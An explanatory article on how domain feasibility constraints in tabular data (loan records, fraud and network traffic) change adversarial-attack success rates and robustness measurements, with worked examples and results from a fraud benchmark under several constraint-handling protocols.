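# Feasibility constraints in adversarial example generation and their effect on measured robustness

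## Adversarial examples and the inputs that can really occur

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice makes the model name the wrong object in a photograph. The idea predates these image attacks. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, dates demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and dates the gradient methods behind later research on image models to 2013.

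Researchers make adversarial examples to measure robustness, meaning how well a model's answers hold up against someone trying to change them. The measurement depends on which altered inputs count. Almost any small change to a photograph produces another possible photograph, but small changes to a loan application or a log of network traffic often produce a record that could never reach the model, such as an application with 3.7 open accounts or a monthly payment that contradicts the loan. An evaluator who counts such records as successful attacks can report a weakness that nobody could exploit.

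A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" and "will default". It receives the input as a feature vector, a list of numbers called features. It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold to choose the class. An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier at the moment of use, without changing the classifier itself. Such attacks also happen outside laboratories. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

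The usual formal definition appears in Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 53 studies. Take a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ whose true class is $y$. An altered input $x'$ is adversarial if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y .$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between the original and the altered input. The subscript $p$ determines how distance is measured. Distance is the largest change to any single feature when $p=\infty$, ordinary straight-line distance when $p=2$, and the number of features that differ when $p=0$. Since features come in different units, evaluators rescale them before measuring distance.

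Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how the output responds to each feature. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just a class. Black-box access is closer to most real situations, but evaluators still run white-box attacks to measure how the model performs in the worst case.

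### A loan record

A hypothetical loan application can show most of what can go wrong. The lender's classifier correctly predicts that the applicant will default, but the applicant wants it to predict repayment.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 |
| Interest rate per month | 1% |
| Term | 36 months |
| Monthly instalment | 332.14 |
| Open credit accounts | 8 |
| Total credit accounts, open and closed | 20 |
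| Credit score from an outside bureau | 640 |
| Purpose: car / debt consolidation / home improvement | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The last row is a one-hot category. A classifier takes numbers as input, so each possible purpose has its own feature, and exactly one of these features equals 1.

The instalment is not free to vary. For a monthly rate $r$ and a term of $n$ months, the standard repayment formula fixes it:

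$$\text{instalment} = \text{amount} \times \frac{r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1} .$$

With the values above, the formula gives an instalment of 332.14. If the attacker raises the loan to 11,000 and keeps the same rate and term, the instalment must become 365.36. The same formula holds in the public loan data of Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender. Several research groups use this data as a test case.

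### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations start from projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark for defences. Several attacks on tabular data also derive from PGD. Of the 19 gradient-based tabular attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 13 adapt a method developed for images.

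PGD needs a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true class. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters $\theta$. PGD holds the parameters still and raises the loss by changing the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update, here with $k$ counting the steps:

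$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^k + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)\right)\right).$$

Step by step, the attacker does the following:

1. Start at the original input $x$, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which says for each feature whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the signs, and move every feature by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
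4. Apply the projection $\Pi$, which moves the result to the nearest point of the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$ if it has left that set.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then give the last point to the classifier.

When the budget limits the change to each feature separately, the projection clips the features, moving any value outside its interval to the nearest endpoint.

To apply this to the loan, we rescale the features so that loan amounts from 0 to 40,000 and instalments from 0 to 1,600 both run from 0 to 1, and choose $\varepsilon = 0.025$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The amount can then move by 400 per step and 1,000 in all, and the instalment by 16 per step and 40 in all. Suppose the gradient points towards a larger amount and a smaller instalment. This is plausible because the two rise and fall together in real data, and a model trained only on such data can give them opposite weights.

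After one step the record has an amount of 10,400 and an instalment of 316.14, and after two steps 10,800 and 300.14. The third step overshoots the budget, and clipping brings the values back to its limits, 11,000 and 292.14. But a loan of 11,000 on these terms costs 365.36 a month, so PGD has produced a record that no lender's system could contain.

PGD can also make the application's purpose invalid. It can turn 0 / 1 / 0 into 0.025 / 0.975 / 0.025, which describes an application mostly for debt consolidation and very slightly for a car and a kitchen. Switching from one purpose to another would change two features by 1 each, forty times the budget. The budget therefore blocks every valid change of purpose, and the only changes it allows are meaningless mixtures. Attacks without such a tight limit can produce values much further from valid ones. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular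 Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump, a black-box attack from image research, against a network traffic classifier and found values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1.

Mądry and colleagues define $\mathcal{S}$ in the PGD formula as the set of perturbations that the adversary may use, so it could in principle include the repayment formula as a constraint. For images they chose a plain distance ball, and most later work did the same, so the usual projection enforces only the budget. Enforcing the repayment formula is harder than clipping to a ball, which takes one line of code, because it requires finding the nearest point that satisfies a nonlinear equation in four features.

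Their evidence that PGD is about as strong as any gradient attack also comes from images. PGD reached very similar losses from 100,000 random starting points around the same picture, which suggests that better solutions are hard to find with gradient methods. Nearly all such starting points around a loan record would already break the repayment formula, so the image result alone does not show that PGD is as strong on loan data.

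### Domain constraints and the feasible set

A domain constraint is a rule that every real input of a domain satisfies. An input is feasible if it satisfies all the domain constraints in force, and the feasible set contains all such inputs. If $\Omega$ stands for the constraints, and $x+\delta \models \Omega$ means that the altered input satisfies them, the perturbations open to an attacker are

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \models \Omega\},$$

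as Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write it. A successful attack has to land where the budget and the feasible set overlap, and on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold as well. The original record always lies in the overlap, because it came from a real loan.

The same work sorts constraints into four types.

| Type | In the loan record | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
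| Immutability | The bureau's credit score stays at 640 | A patient's blood group |
| Bounds | The loan amount is above 0 | An age between 0 and 120 |
| Feature type | Accounts are whole numbers; exactly one purpose equals 1 | A yes/no flag is 0 or 1 |
| Relations between features | The repayment formula; open accounts do not exceed total accounts | A web address is at least as long as its hostname |

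Evaluators need these rules in a form that a program can check. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines a small language for writing them, with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". One rule for Lending Club requires that the term equal 36 or 60 and that open accounts not exceed total accounts. A rule can also refer to a feature's original value, so it can allow a number to rise but not fall.

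The lists of constraints can be long, and they differ considerably between domains. For Lending Club, the team listed 94 bounds, 19 immutable features and 10 relations, 7 of them nonlinear. For a dataset of botnet traffic, they listed 324 immutable features and 360 relations.

How often an ordinary attack breaks feasibility constraints depends more on their type than on their number. If 8 of 20 accounts are open, a small perturbation will rarely make the number of open accounts exceed the total. But an attack that changes the amount and the instalment separately will almost certainly break the exact equation between them. Small continuous changes break one-hot categories just as easily.

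Whether an input counts as feasible also depends on which constraints someone has written down. The constraint checker, the program that tests whether an input is feasible, will pass the loan of 11,000 at 292.14 a month if it checks only the bounds. In the extreme case, a dataset has almost nothing to check. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit models, includes a set of card transactions whose publishers disguised most features with a mathematical transformation, so outsiders can't tell which combinations of those features are valid.

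A feasible record can still be a poor adversarial example. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the case of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. The new record is valid and differs in only one feature, but a lender who now refuses the loan is making the right decision. A record can also satisfy every written rule and still look odd to a loan officer, for instance when the stated income does not fit the stated job. Domain constraints exclude impossible records, but not those that are merely suspicious or those for which the correct decision has changed.

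### What an attacker can change

Immutability differs from the other three types because it is a limit on attacker capability, the set of features that a particular attacker can change. A credit score of 780 breaks no rule of lending, and many applicants have one, but this applicant cannot edit the bureau's files to get it. The limit would be different for a corrupt employee of the bureau. Conversely, the applicant can type a loan amount of minus 5 into the form, but the resulting record would be infeasible.

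Zeng and colleagues therefore handle immutability and domain constraints separately in their code. A mask of zeros and ones cancels every change to an immutable feature, and another operation restores the domain constraints. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) also limits which features its attacks can alter, but reports that the gradient attacks do not fully encode feasibility. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of network intrusion data, lets the attacker change every feature and leaves constraints on immutability, type, range and relations between features to future evaluations.

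The feature vector is also distinct from the thing it describes, and the applicant controls it only indirectly, by filling in a form. The lender's software calculates the remaining features, including the instalment. Asking for 11,000 changes the instalment automatically, and no entry on the form would produce 292.14.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, studied this problem in software, where the gap between feature vectors and real objects is widest. A feature mapping turns a real object, such as an Android app, into a vector. Reversing the mapping is difficult because a given vector may correspond to no app or to many. To add one harmless-looking feature to an app, an attacker has to insert working code, which also adds features the attacker did not choose. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect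 features, and they can help the attack or spoil it.

The paper shows that a real object can evade the classifier only if some feature vector does so under the constraints that hold for vectors. The converse requires that the attacker be able to produce any allowed change to the vector by changing the object. This condition nearly holds for pixels, holds only in part for loans, and does not hold for apps. A feasible loan record that fools the classifier is therefore a candidate for a real attack, but someone must still get the application through the lender's other checks.

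### Four treatments of infeasible outputs

An evaluator who knows the constraints still has to decide where, if anywhere, to apply them. The simplest choice is to run an unconstrained attack and count every misclassified output within the perturbation budget as a success, including the loan at 292.14 a month.

Post-hoc filtering runs the same attack and then discards the infeasible outputs, including the loan. The evaluator learns that this output was impossible, but not whether a feasible one could have been found.

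Post-hoc repair alters the finished output once to make it feasible. In the example, the evaluator sets the instalment to 365.36 and the purpose back to plain debt consolidation, then runs the classifier again, which may well go back to predicting default. Silva and colleagues repaired their network records by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the largest value in each one-hot group. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the classifier's predictions without this repair and 42.9% with it. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes a more elaborate attack called CaFA, which perturbs a record, checks it against rules partly learned from data, and adjusts features if the record fails.

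A constraint-aware attack applies the constraints at every step of its search. Zeng and colleagues' version recalculates the instalment from the formula after each step. The loan would pass through 10,400 with an instalment of 345.43 and 10,800 with 358.71 before reaching 11,000 with 365.36, and the attack would compute each new gradient from a record with the correct instalment. Other constraint-aware attacks add a penalty for broken constraints to the loss, or search without gradients.

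Published labels for attacks are not reliable. Silva and colleagues call their repaired attacks "constrained", although they apply the feasibility rules only after the attack has finished.

### Scoring an attack

Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs after the attack has altered them. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two add up to 1 only if the attack starts solely from inputs the model had classified correctly.

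An evaluator who requires adversarial examples to be feasible must also decide how to score infeasible outputs. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues count them as failed attacks, so they do not lower the model's measured robustness. The feasible success rate treats them the same way, since it is the share of all attacked inputs for which the attack finds a feasible input that the model misclassifies.

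Suppose 1,000 loans ended in default and the classifier flags 900 of them. An attack alters those 900 and causes the classifier to miss 600 of them, but only 150 of the 600 altered loans are feasible.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, constraints ignored | 600 / 900 | 66.7% |
| Robust accuracy, constraints ignored | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Feasible success rate | 150 / 900 | 16.7% |
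| Robust accuracy, infeasible outputs count as failed attacks | 750 / 1,000 | 75% |
| Feasible share of the successful outputs | 150 / 600 | 25% |

The last row is what Zeng and colleagues call the filtered success rate. It resembles the feasible success rate but behaves quite differently, because an attack that fools the model only four times in a thousand scores 100% if all four records are feasible.

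An attack can fool a model on every record without producing one feasible example. In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD against neural networks. It fooled the model for 22.2% of the original records on Lending Club and for all of them on botnet traffic, but its feasible success rate was zero on both datasets. The zero rates are specific to PGD, and an attack built around the constraints may do much better against the same network.

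Fraud detection needs a measure besides accuracy because fraud is rare. In the card data that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent, or about 17 in every 10,000. A model that labels all 10,000 legitimate is 99.83% accurate. A model that flags 34 transactions, including 12 of the 17 frauds, is far more useful, but its accuracy is lower, at 99.73%.

Precision is the share of alarms that really are fraud, here 12 of 34, and recall is the share of fraud that sets off an alarm, here 12 of 17. Lowering the alarm threshold never reduces recall but usually reduces precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and a perfect model scores 1. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a model that guesses at random scores the share of positive cases.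 That share is 0.0017 for the card data and 0.20 for the Lending Club set in *FraudBench*, so a score of 0.30 is far above chance for cards and only somewhat above it for loans. Robust PR-AUC is the same area computed on the altered inputs, and it does not measure whether those inputs are feasible.

There is a solid case for preferring PR-AUC to accuracy, but not for the common claim that PR-AUC is also better than the area under the ROC curve when one class is rare. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of legitimate cases that set off a false alarm. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that the ROC area treats all false alarms alike, while PR-AUC gives more weight to those with high scores. PR-AUC therefore suits a fraud team that has time to check only the highest-scoring cases. It suits a lender less well if missed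 defaults are the expensive mistake, or if applicants come from groups with different default rates, since PR-AUC can favour improvements in the group with more defaults.

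## What filtering can and cannot prove

Of the 900 loans attacked in the earlier example, filtering left 150 feasible records that fooled the classifier. Each of those 150 applicants therefore has a possible application that the lender would wrongly accept. Filtering cannot show whether the other 750 do too, because the attack may have missed a feasible record that would have worked.

### Lower and upper bounds

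What the evaluator would like to know is the true feasible success rate, $F^*$: the share of attacked inputs that have at least one feasible adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Only a perfect constraint-aware attack would be sure to reach it. Let $F_{\text{filter}}$ be the feasible success rate measured by filtering, and let $U^*$ be the share of attacked inputs that have any adversarial example within the budget, feasible or not. Then

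$$F_{\text{filter}} \;\le\; F^* \;\le\; U^* .$$

The left-hand inequality holds because every output that passes the filter is a feasible adversarial example. The right-hand inequality holds because ignoring the constraints can only add to the perturbations an attacker may use.

A high attack success rate after filtering is conclusive evidence of vulnerability. If a lender tolerates a rate of 5% and filtering already finds 15%, the evaluator can stop there. A low rate is inconclusive because the search may have missed feasible examples. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for financial sentences, where the attacker searches a finite list of paraphrases. A paraphrase that stays close in meaning and changes the predicted sentiment proves the vulnerability without further theory, but a failed search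 shows only that no paraphrase on the list worked.

If an attack fails on all of $n$ independently drawn inputs, its success rate is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ with confidence $1-\delta$. After 300 failures and no successes, for example, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This bound applies only to the attack that was tested, and a better attack might succeed on every input. A failed search is stronger evidence about the model if the candidates lie close enough together to cover the whole allowed region, but the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the input can vary.

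Two attacks on the same network can give very different results. Simonetto and colleagues used botnet data to attack a neural network called TabNet with CAPGD, a gradient attack that repairs the record at every step. CAPGD found no feasible adversarial examples and left accuracy at its original 96.1%. Their genetic search, MOEVA, reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

The upper bound is hard to use because it requires a perfect unconstrained attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that checking every perturbation within the budget is in general computationally intractable, so an attack can only show that robust accuracy is no higher than some figure. An unconstrained attack that succeeds on 20% of inputs shows that $U^*$ is at least 20%, but it sets no upper limit on $F^*$, which could be 60%.

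Constraints can help an attack find more adversarial examples, but only if its search is imperfect, because they can steer it away from dead ends. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues found more feasible adversarial loans after they barred their attack from changing some features.

All of this assumes that the constraint checker is right. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of constraints sound if every vector that satisfies it could really occur, and complete if every vector that could occur satisfies it. A missing rule makes the set unsound. Some records that pass the filter may then be impossible, so $F_{\text{filter}}$ is no longer a safe lower bound. A rule that is too strict makes the set incomplete, so the filter discards some genuine attacks, but the lower bound still holds.

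In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues warn of both errors. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate soundness by altering real records to break a rule they know holds, then counting how often their constraints detect the violation.

### Equality constraints

The lower bound is weakest when a constraint is an equation. If two features each range from −1 to 1, the possible pairs fill a square. If the features must also be equal, the feasible pairs lie on the square's diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so a point drawn at random from the square has probability zero of landing on it.

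Attack outputs, like random points, usually miss the line, because nothing ties the changes in the two features together. There are exceptions. For example, if the gradient favours raising both features, sign steps of equal size keep the point on the diagonal. With the repayment formula, however, raising both features still breaks the constraint. If PGD, with the step sizes used earlier, raises both the loan amount and the instalment, one step takes them to 10,400 and 348.14, but the formula requires an instalment of 345.43 for that loan amount.

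*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier paper on the CAPGD attack, accepts an input only if the penalty for each constraint is exactly zero. An evaluator could allow some tolerance, if only for rounding, but the benefit is limited. If the two features may differ by 0.01, the feasible band covers about 1% of the square. With three such equations between separate pairs of features, about one random point in a million is feasible. Repeating the attack from new starting points raises the odds slowly.

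The rate after filtering can therefore be zero even if the model is vulnerable on every input. Based on this argument alone, one would expect plain PGD to score zero on Lending Club, as it did in the 2021 experiments.

### An example with two features

A small example shows the gap and how much depends on the details of a repair. The input starts at $(0,0)$, and each feature may move by at most 1. An input is feasible only if $x_1 = x_2$. The label flips when the score $2x_1 - x_2$ reaches 0.8.

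On the diagonal both features equal $t$, and the score is $2t - t = t$. Every feasible point from $(0.8, 0.8)$ to $(1,1)$ therefore flips the label, and the model is vulnerable.

An unconstrained attack raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ as far as the budget allows, reaching $(1,-1)$, where the score is 3. The label flips, but the checker rejects the point, so the evaluator records a failure. For a test set of such inputs, the success rate measured after filtering would be 0%, when the true rate is 100%.

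With the budget reduced to 0.5, the unconstrained attack reaches $(0.5,-0.5)$ with a score of 1.5. The label again flips, and the checker again rejects the point. This time the best feasible point is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its score of 0.5 is too low to flip the label. The model really is robust at this budget, but filtering gives the same zero as it did at the larger budget.

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) measure robustness at a point by the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Here, if distance is the largest change to either feature, the nearest adversarial example is about 0.27 away when the evaluator ignores feasibility and 0.8 away when the evaluator enforces it. At any budget between the two, a perfect unconstrained attack always succeeds but no feasible attack does, so the upper bound can be as far from the truth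 as the lower one.

Repairing the attack's output once, by moving it from $(1,-1)$ to the nearest feasible point, $(0,0)$, undoes the whole attack. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues similarly failed to produce usable adversarial examples when they asked a solver for a feasible record close to PGD's output. A different repair, overwriting $x_2$ with the value of $x_1$, gives $(1,1)$, which has a score of 1 and flips the label. Overwriting $x_1$ with the value of $x_2$ gives $(-1,-1)$, which has a score of −1 and is worse than not attacking.

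Even the nearest feasible point depends on the choice of units. If a change in $x_1$ counted three times as much towards the distance, the nearest feasible point to $(1,-1)$ would be $(0.8, 0.8)$, and the repair would succeed.

The result also depends on when the attack stops. Some attacks stop at the first misclassification, which with sign steps of 0.1 occurs at $(0.3,-0.3)$, where the score is 0.9. Overwriting $x_2$ there gives $(0.3, 0.3)$, and the label flips back. The same repair works from $(1,-1)$ because the attack had gone much further than needed. Pierazzi and colleagues note more generally that moving a maximum-confidence attack into the feasible region can never increase its confidence, while moving an attack that only just succeeds can increase or decrease it.

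A sign step of size $\alpha$ takes $(0,0)$ to $(\alpha,-\alpha)$, and the nearest feasible point is $(0,0)$. An attack that repairs its example after every step therefore returns to its start, however many steps it takes.

A plain gradient step changes each feature in proportion to its slope, which is 2 for the first feature and −1 for the second. With a step size of 0.2, the attack moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0.4,-0.2)$, and the nearest feasible point is $(0.1, 0.1)$. Each further step adds 0.1 to both features, and the label flips at the eighth step.

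This success assumes that the projection finds the nearest point that satisfies both the budget and the constraint. If a program instead clips to the budget first and then moves to the diagonal, its steps shrink from $(0.7,0.7)$ onwards, and it approaches $(0.8,0.8)$ without ever reaching it.

| Treatment | End point | Score | Feasible and flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the unconstrained output | (1, −1) | 3 | No: infeasible |
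| Repair once, to the nearest feasible point | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Repair once, overwrite $x_2$ with $x_1$ | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Repair once, overwrite $x_1$ with $x_2$ | (−1, −1) | −1 | No |
| Sign steps, nearest feasible point every time | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Sign steps, overwrite $x_2$ with $x_1$ every time | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| Plain gradient steps, nearest feasible point every time | (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |

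The sign step fails because it ignores that $x_1$ matters twice as much as $x_2$. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) identifies the sign step as the steepest step when distance means the largest change to any one feature, but the projection in the example uses straight-line distance.

According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), taking a plain gradient step from any optimum and projecting back returns the same point. In the example, only $(1,1)$ satisfies this condition. With sign steps, every feasible point satisfies it, so the attack stays where it starts.

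Projection can also spoil helpful-looking directions other than signs, as Lapucci and Scuppa (2026) show in *Fully Convergent Projection-based Methods with Momentum under Nonconvex Geometric Constraints*. They minimise $x_1^2/2 + x_2^2 - 3x_2$ and allow at most one of the two variables to differ from zero, a rule similar to that for a one-hot category. At $(1,0)$, moving in the direction $(1,3)$ lowers the function. A short step of length $t$ in that direction leads to $(1+t, 3t)$, but the projection keeps only the larger coordinate. The result, $(1+t, 0)$, has a higher value than the starting point. An algorithm that keeps shortening its step until the function falls would never stop.

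An attack can avoid this problem by skipping the projection. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes attacks that use the gradient to estimate which point in the allowed set is best, then move part of the way towards it. In the two-feature example that point is $(1,1)$, so the first step heads in the right direction.

Overwriting works with sign steps here, but partly by luck. If the score were $2x_2 - x_1$, the sign step would lower $x_1$, the repair would lower $x_2$ with it, and the attack would end at $(-1,-1)$. The feasible adversarial examples would still be at the other end of the diagonal. Simonetto et al. and Zeng et al. both use overwriting. For a loan, the natural feature to overwrite is the instalment, but the gradient for the loan amount alone leaves out the resulting change in the instalment.

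The result thus depends on the repair rule and the step rule as well as on the timing. An evaluator who applies the constraints at every step, with sign steps and nearest-point projection, can miss an adversarial example that they would have found with a single crude repair at the end.

The example can also be used to test an attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recommends altering a defence so that it must have adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its results on the unaltered defence should not be trusted. For tabular data, the planted adversarial examples should be feasible. An unconstrained attack followed by filtering fails this test on the two-feature model.

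### How to count infeasible outputs

Two evaluators can filter the same outputs and still publish very different success rates. Suppose they attack 100 inputs that the classifier classified correctly. Of the 100 outputs, 80 flip the label, 10 are feasible, and 4 meet both conditions.

| Convention | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore feasibility | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Drop infeasible outputs from the count | 4 / 10 | 40% |
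| Feasible share of the flips | 4 / 80 | 5% |
| Count infeasible outputs as failures | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Put the original input back in place of each infeasible output | 4 / 100 | 4% |

Only the 4% is the feasible success rate. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the same denominator for the ordinary success rate, so readers can compare the two directly.

Dropping the infeasible outputs is the most misleading choice because it changes which inputs the rate describes. A second attack on the same 100 inputs might produce 60 feasible outputs, 15 of which flip the label. It would have found almost four times as many usable adversarial examples as the first attack, but its rate would be 25%, compared with 40% for the first.

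The inputs that pass the filter may also be an unrepresentative sample. If the gradient vanishes for a record, the attack leaves the record unchanged, and an unchanged record is always feasible. Such records pass the filter, count as failed attacks, and make the model look robust.

Replacing infeasible outputs with the original inputs gives the same 4% as counting them as failed attacks, as long as the model classified all the originals correctly and the evaluator is measuring accuracy. With PR-AUC, the convention is easier to misread. If no output is feasible, the evaluator scores the original data, and the "robust" PR-AUC is the ordinary one. This seems to have happened in *FraudBench*. On two datasets where no output was feasible, the filtered score of Zeng and colleagues equals the clean score. Their text describes discarding infeasible outputs, but that would have left nothing to score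 on these datasets.

None of the rates in the table estimates $F^*$. Given only the filtered outputs, the true rate could be anything from 4% to 100%. If the unconstrained attack were known to be perfect, the 20 inputs it failed to flip would be safe, and the range would narrow to between 4% and 80%. Readers can calculate all of these figures if the evaluator publishes the numbers of inputs attacked, flipped, feasible, and both flipped and feasible.

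### When filtering is the right measure

Some attackers don't know the constraints. They run an ordinary attack, submit the result, and succeed only if it happens to be feasible. For these attackers, the feasible success rate after filtering measures the actual threat, not just a lower bound on it.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, give the main argument for taking filtering seriously. A system that detects impossible inputs could discard them, since no honest user would send one. In their experiments with network intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke a constraint, and a validity check alone would have stopped those examples. However, they don't conclude that filtering is enough, and they also build attacks that try to satisfy the constraints.

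It is a strong assumption that an attacker does not know the constraints, especially in a white-box attack, where the attacker would have to know the lender's model fully but not the repayment formula. An attacker with a sample of records could learn even unpublished constraints automatically, as Sheatsley and colleagues and Ben-Tov and colleagues both do. An attacker who can see which submissions the system rejects may also learn from the rejections, or attack the classifier and its validity check together.

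Filtering is also the right way to measure what a deployed validity check stops. In the example with 100 inputs, the check would catch 76 of the 80 outputs that fool the classifier, or 95%. The feasible share of the flips, 5%, is the useful figure here because it is the proportion of otherwise successful attacks that get past the check. The evaluator has to filter with the same rules that run in deployment, since a stricter research checker would make the deployed one look better than it is.

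Such an evaluation should also count the genuine records the check rejects, because a check that rejected everything would stop every attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of real test records that satisfy all the constraints. Their mining procedure accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training samples break it. One such rule would reject few honest applicants, but a long list of them could reject a noticeable number.

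## One fraud benchmark under three protocols

The two-feature example shows that filtering can miss every feasible attack. Zeng and colleagues designed *FraudBench* to measure how often this happens on real data. They kept the data, trained model, perturbation budget and random seed the same, and changed only how they handled domain constraints and immutable features.

### Data, attack and protocols

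The benchmark uses four public datasets. Two of them, the Lending Club loans and the card transactions with disguised features, appeared earlier. The other two are IEEE-CIS, which contains online payments from a 2019 fraud-detection competition, and Sparkov, which contains simulated card transactions. The disguised card data have no rules to check, so filtering cannot change the results on them, and they serve as a control.

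The main model is an ordinary neural network. For each of three random seeds, all the protocols use the same trained copy. The attack is a version of CAPGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 in $L_\infty$ distance. Zeng and colleagues measure that distance after preprocessing, so a standardised feature can move by at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

| Protocol | During the attack | After the attack |
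|---|---|---|
| A: unconstrained | Enforce the budget only | Score every output |
| B: filtered | Same outputs as A | Keep only the feasible outputs |
| C1: projection | Enforce the budget, then restore the main constraints, at every step | Score every output |
| C2: projection and mask | As C1, but immutable features never move | Score every output |

One step of C1 is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal G}\left(\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(t)} + \Delta^{(t)},\, x\right)\right).$$

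Here $\Delta^{(t)}$ is the attack's proposed change, $\mathrm{Proj}_\varepsilon$ brings the record back within the budget around the original $x$, and $\Pi_{\mathcal G}$ changes the record so that it satisfies the constraints again. On Lending Club, $\Pi_{\mathcal G}$ overwrites the instalment with the value from the repayment formula.

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it restores the one-hot categories. If $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the features of one category, the largest becomes 1 and the others become 0:

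$$\Pi(z)_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j = \arg\max_k z_k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A card type of 0.08 / 0.93 / 0.05 thus becomes 0 / 1 / 0.

C2 also multiplies each proposed change by the mask of zeros and ones described earlier. Under this mask, a borrower can change the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but not the credit bureau's records or the lender's internal features. A card fraudster can change some details of a transaction, but not the institution's internal risk features.

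Zeng and colleagues count a flip whenever the attack changes the model's prediction. A feasible flip must also pass the constraint checker.

### Feasible flips

The table gives averages over the three seeds.

| Dataset | Measure | Unaltered data | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| | Feasible flips | | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
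| | Feasible share of records | | 0.1% | 99.8% | 77.6% | 100% |
| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| | Feasible flips | | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| | Feasible share of records | | 0% | 100% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| | Feasible flips | | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| | Feasible share of records | | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
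| Disguised card data | PR-AUC | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |
| | Feasible flips | | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

The largest gap is on Lending Club. Filtering leaves an average of 3.7 feasible flips per seed, or 11 across three runs. Recalculating the instalment at every step raises the average to 2,071.0, about 560 times as many. The filtered count is therefore a poor measure of the model's safety.

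The mask only removes options from the attacker, but it raised the count of feasible flips further, from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2. The increase came almost entirely from the feasible share of flips, which rose from 73.2% to 100%. The total number of flips hardly changed, since C1 produced about 2,071.0 / 0.732 ≈ 2,829.

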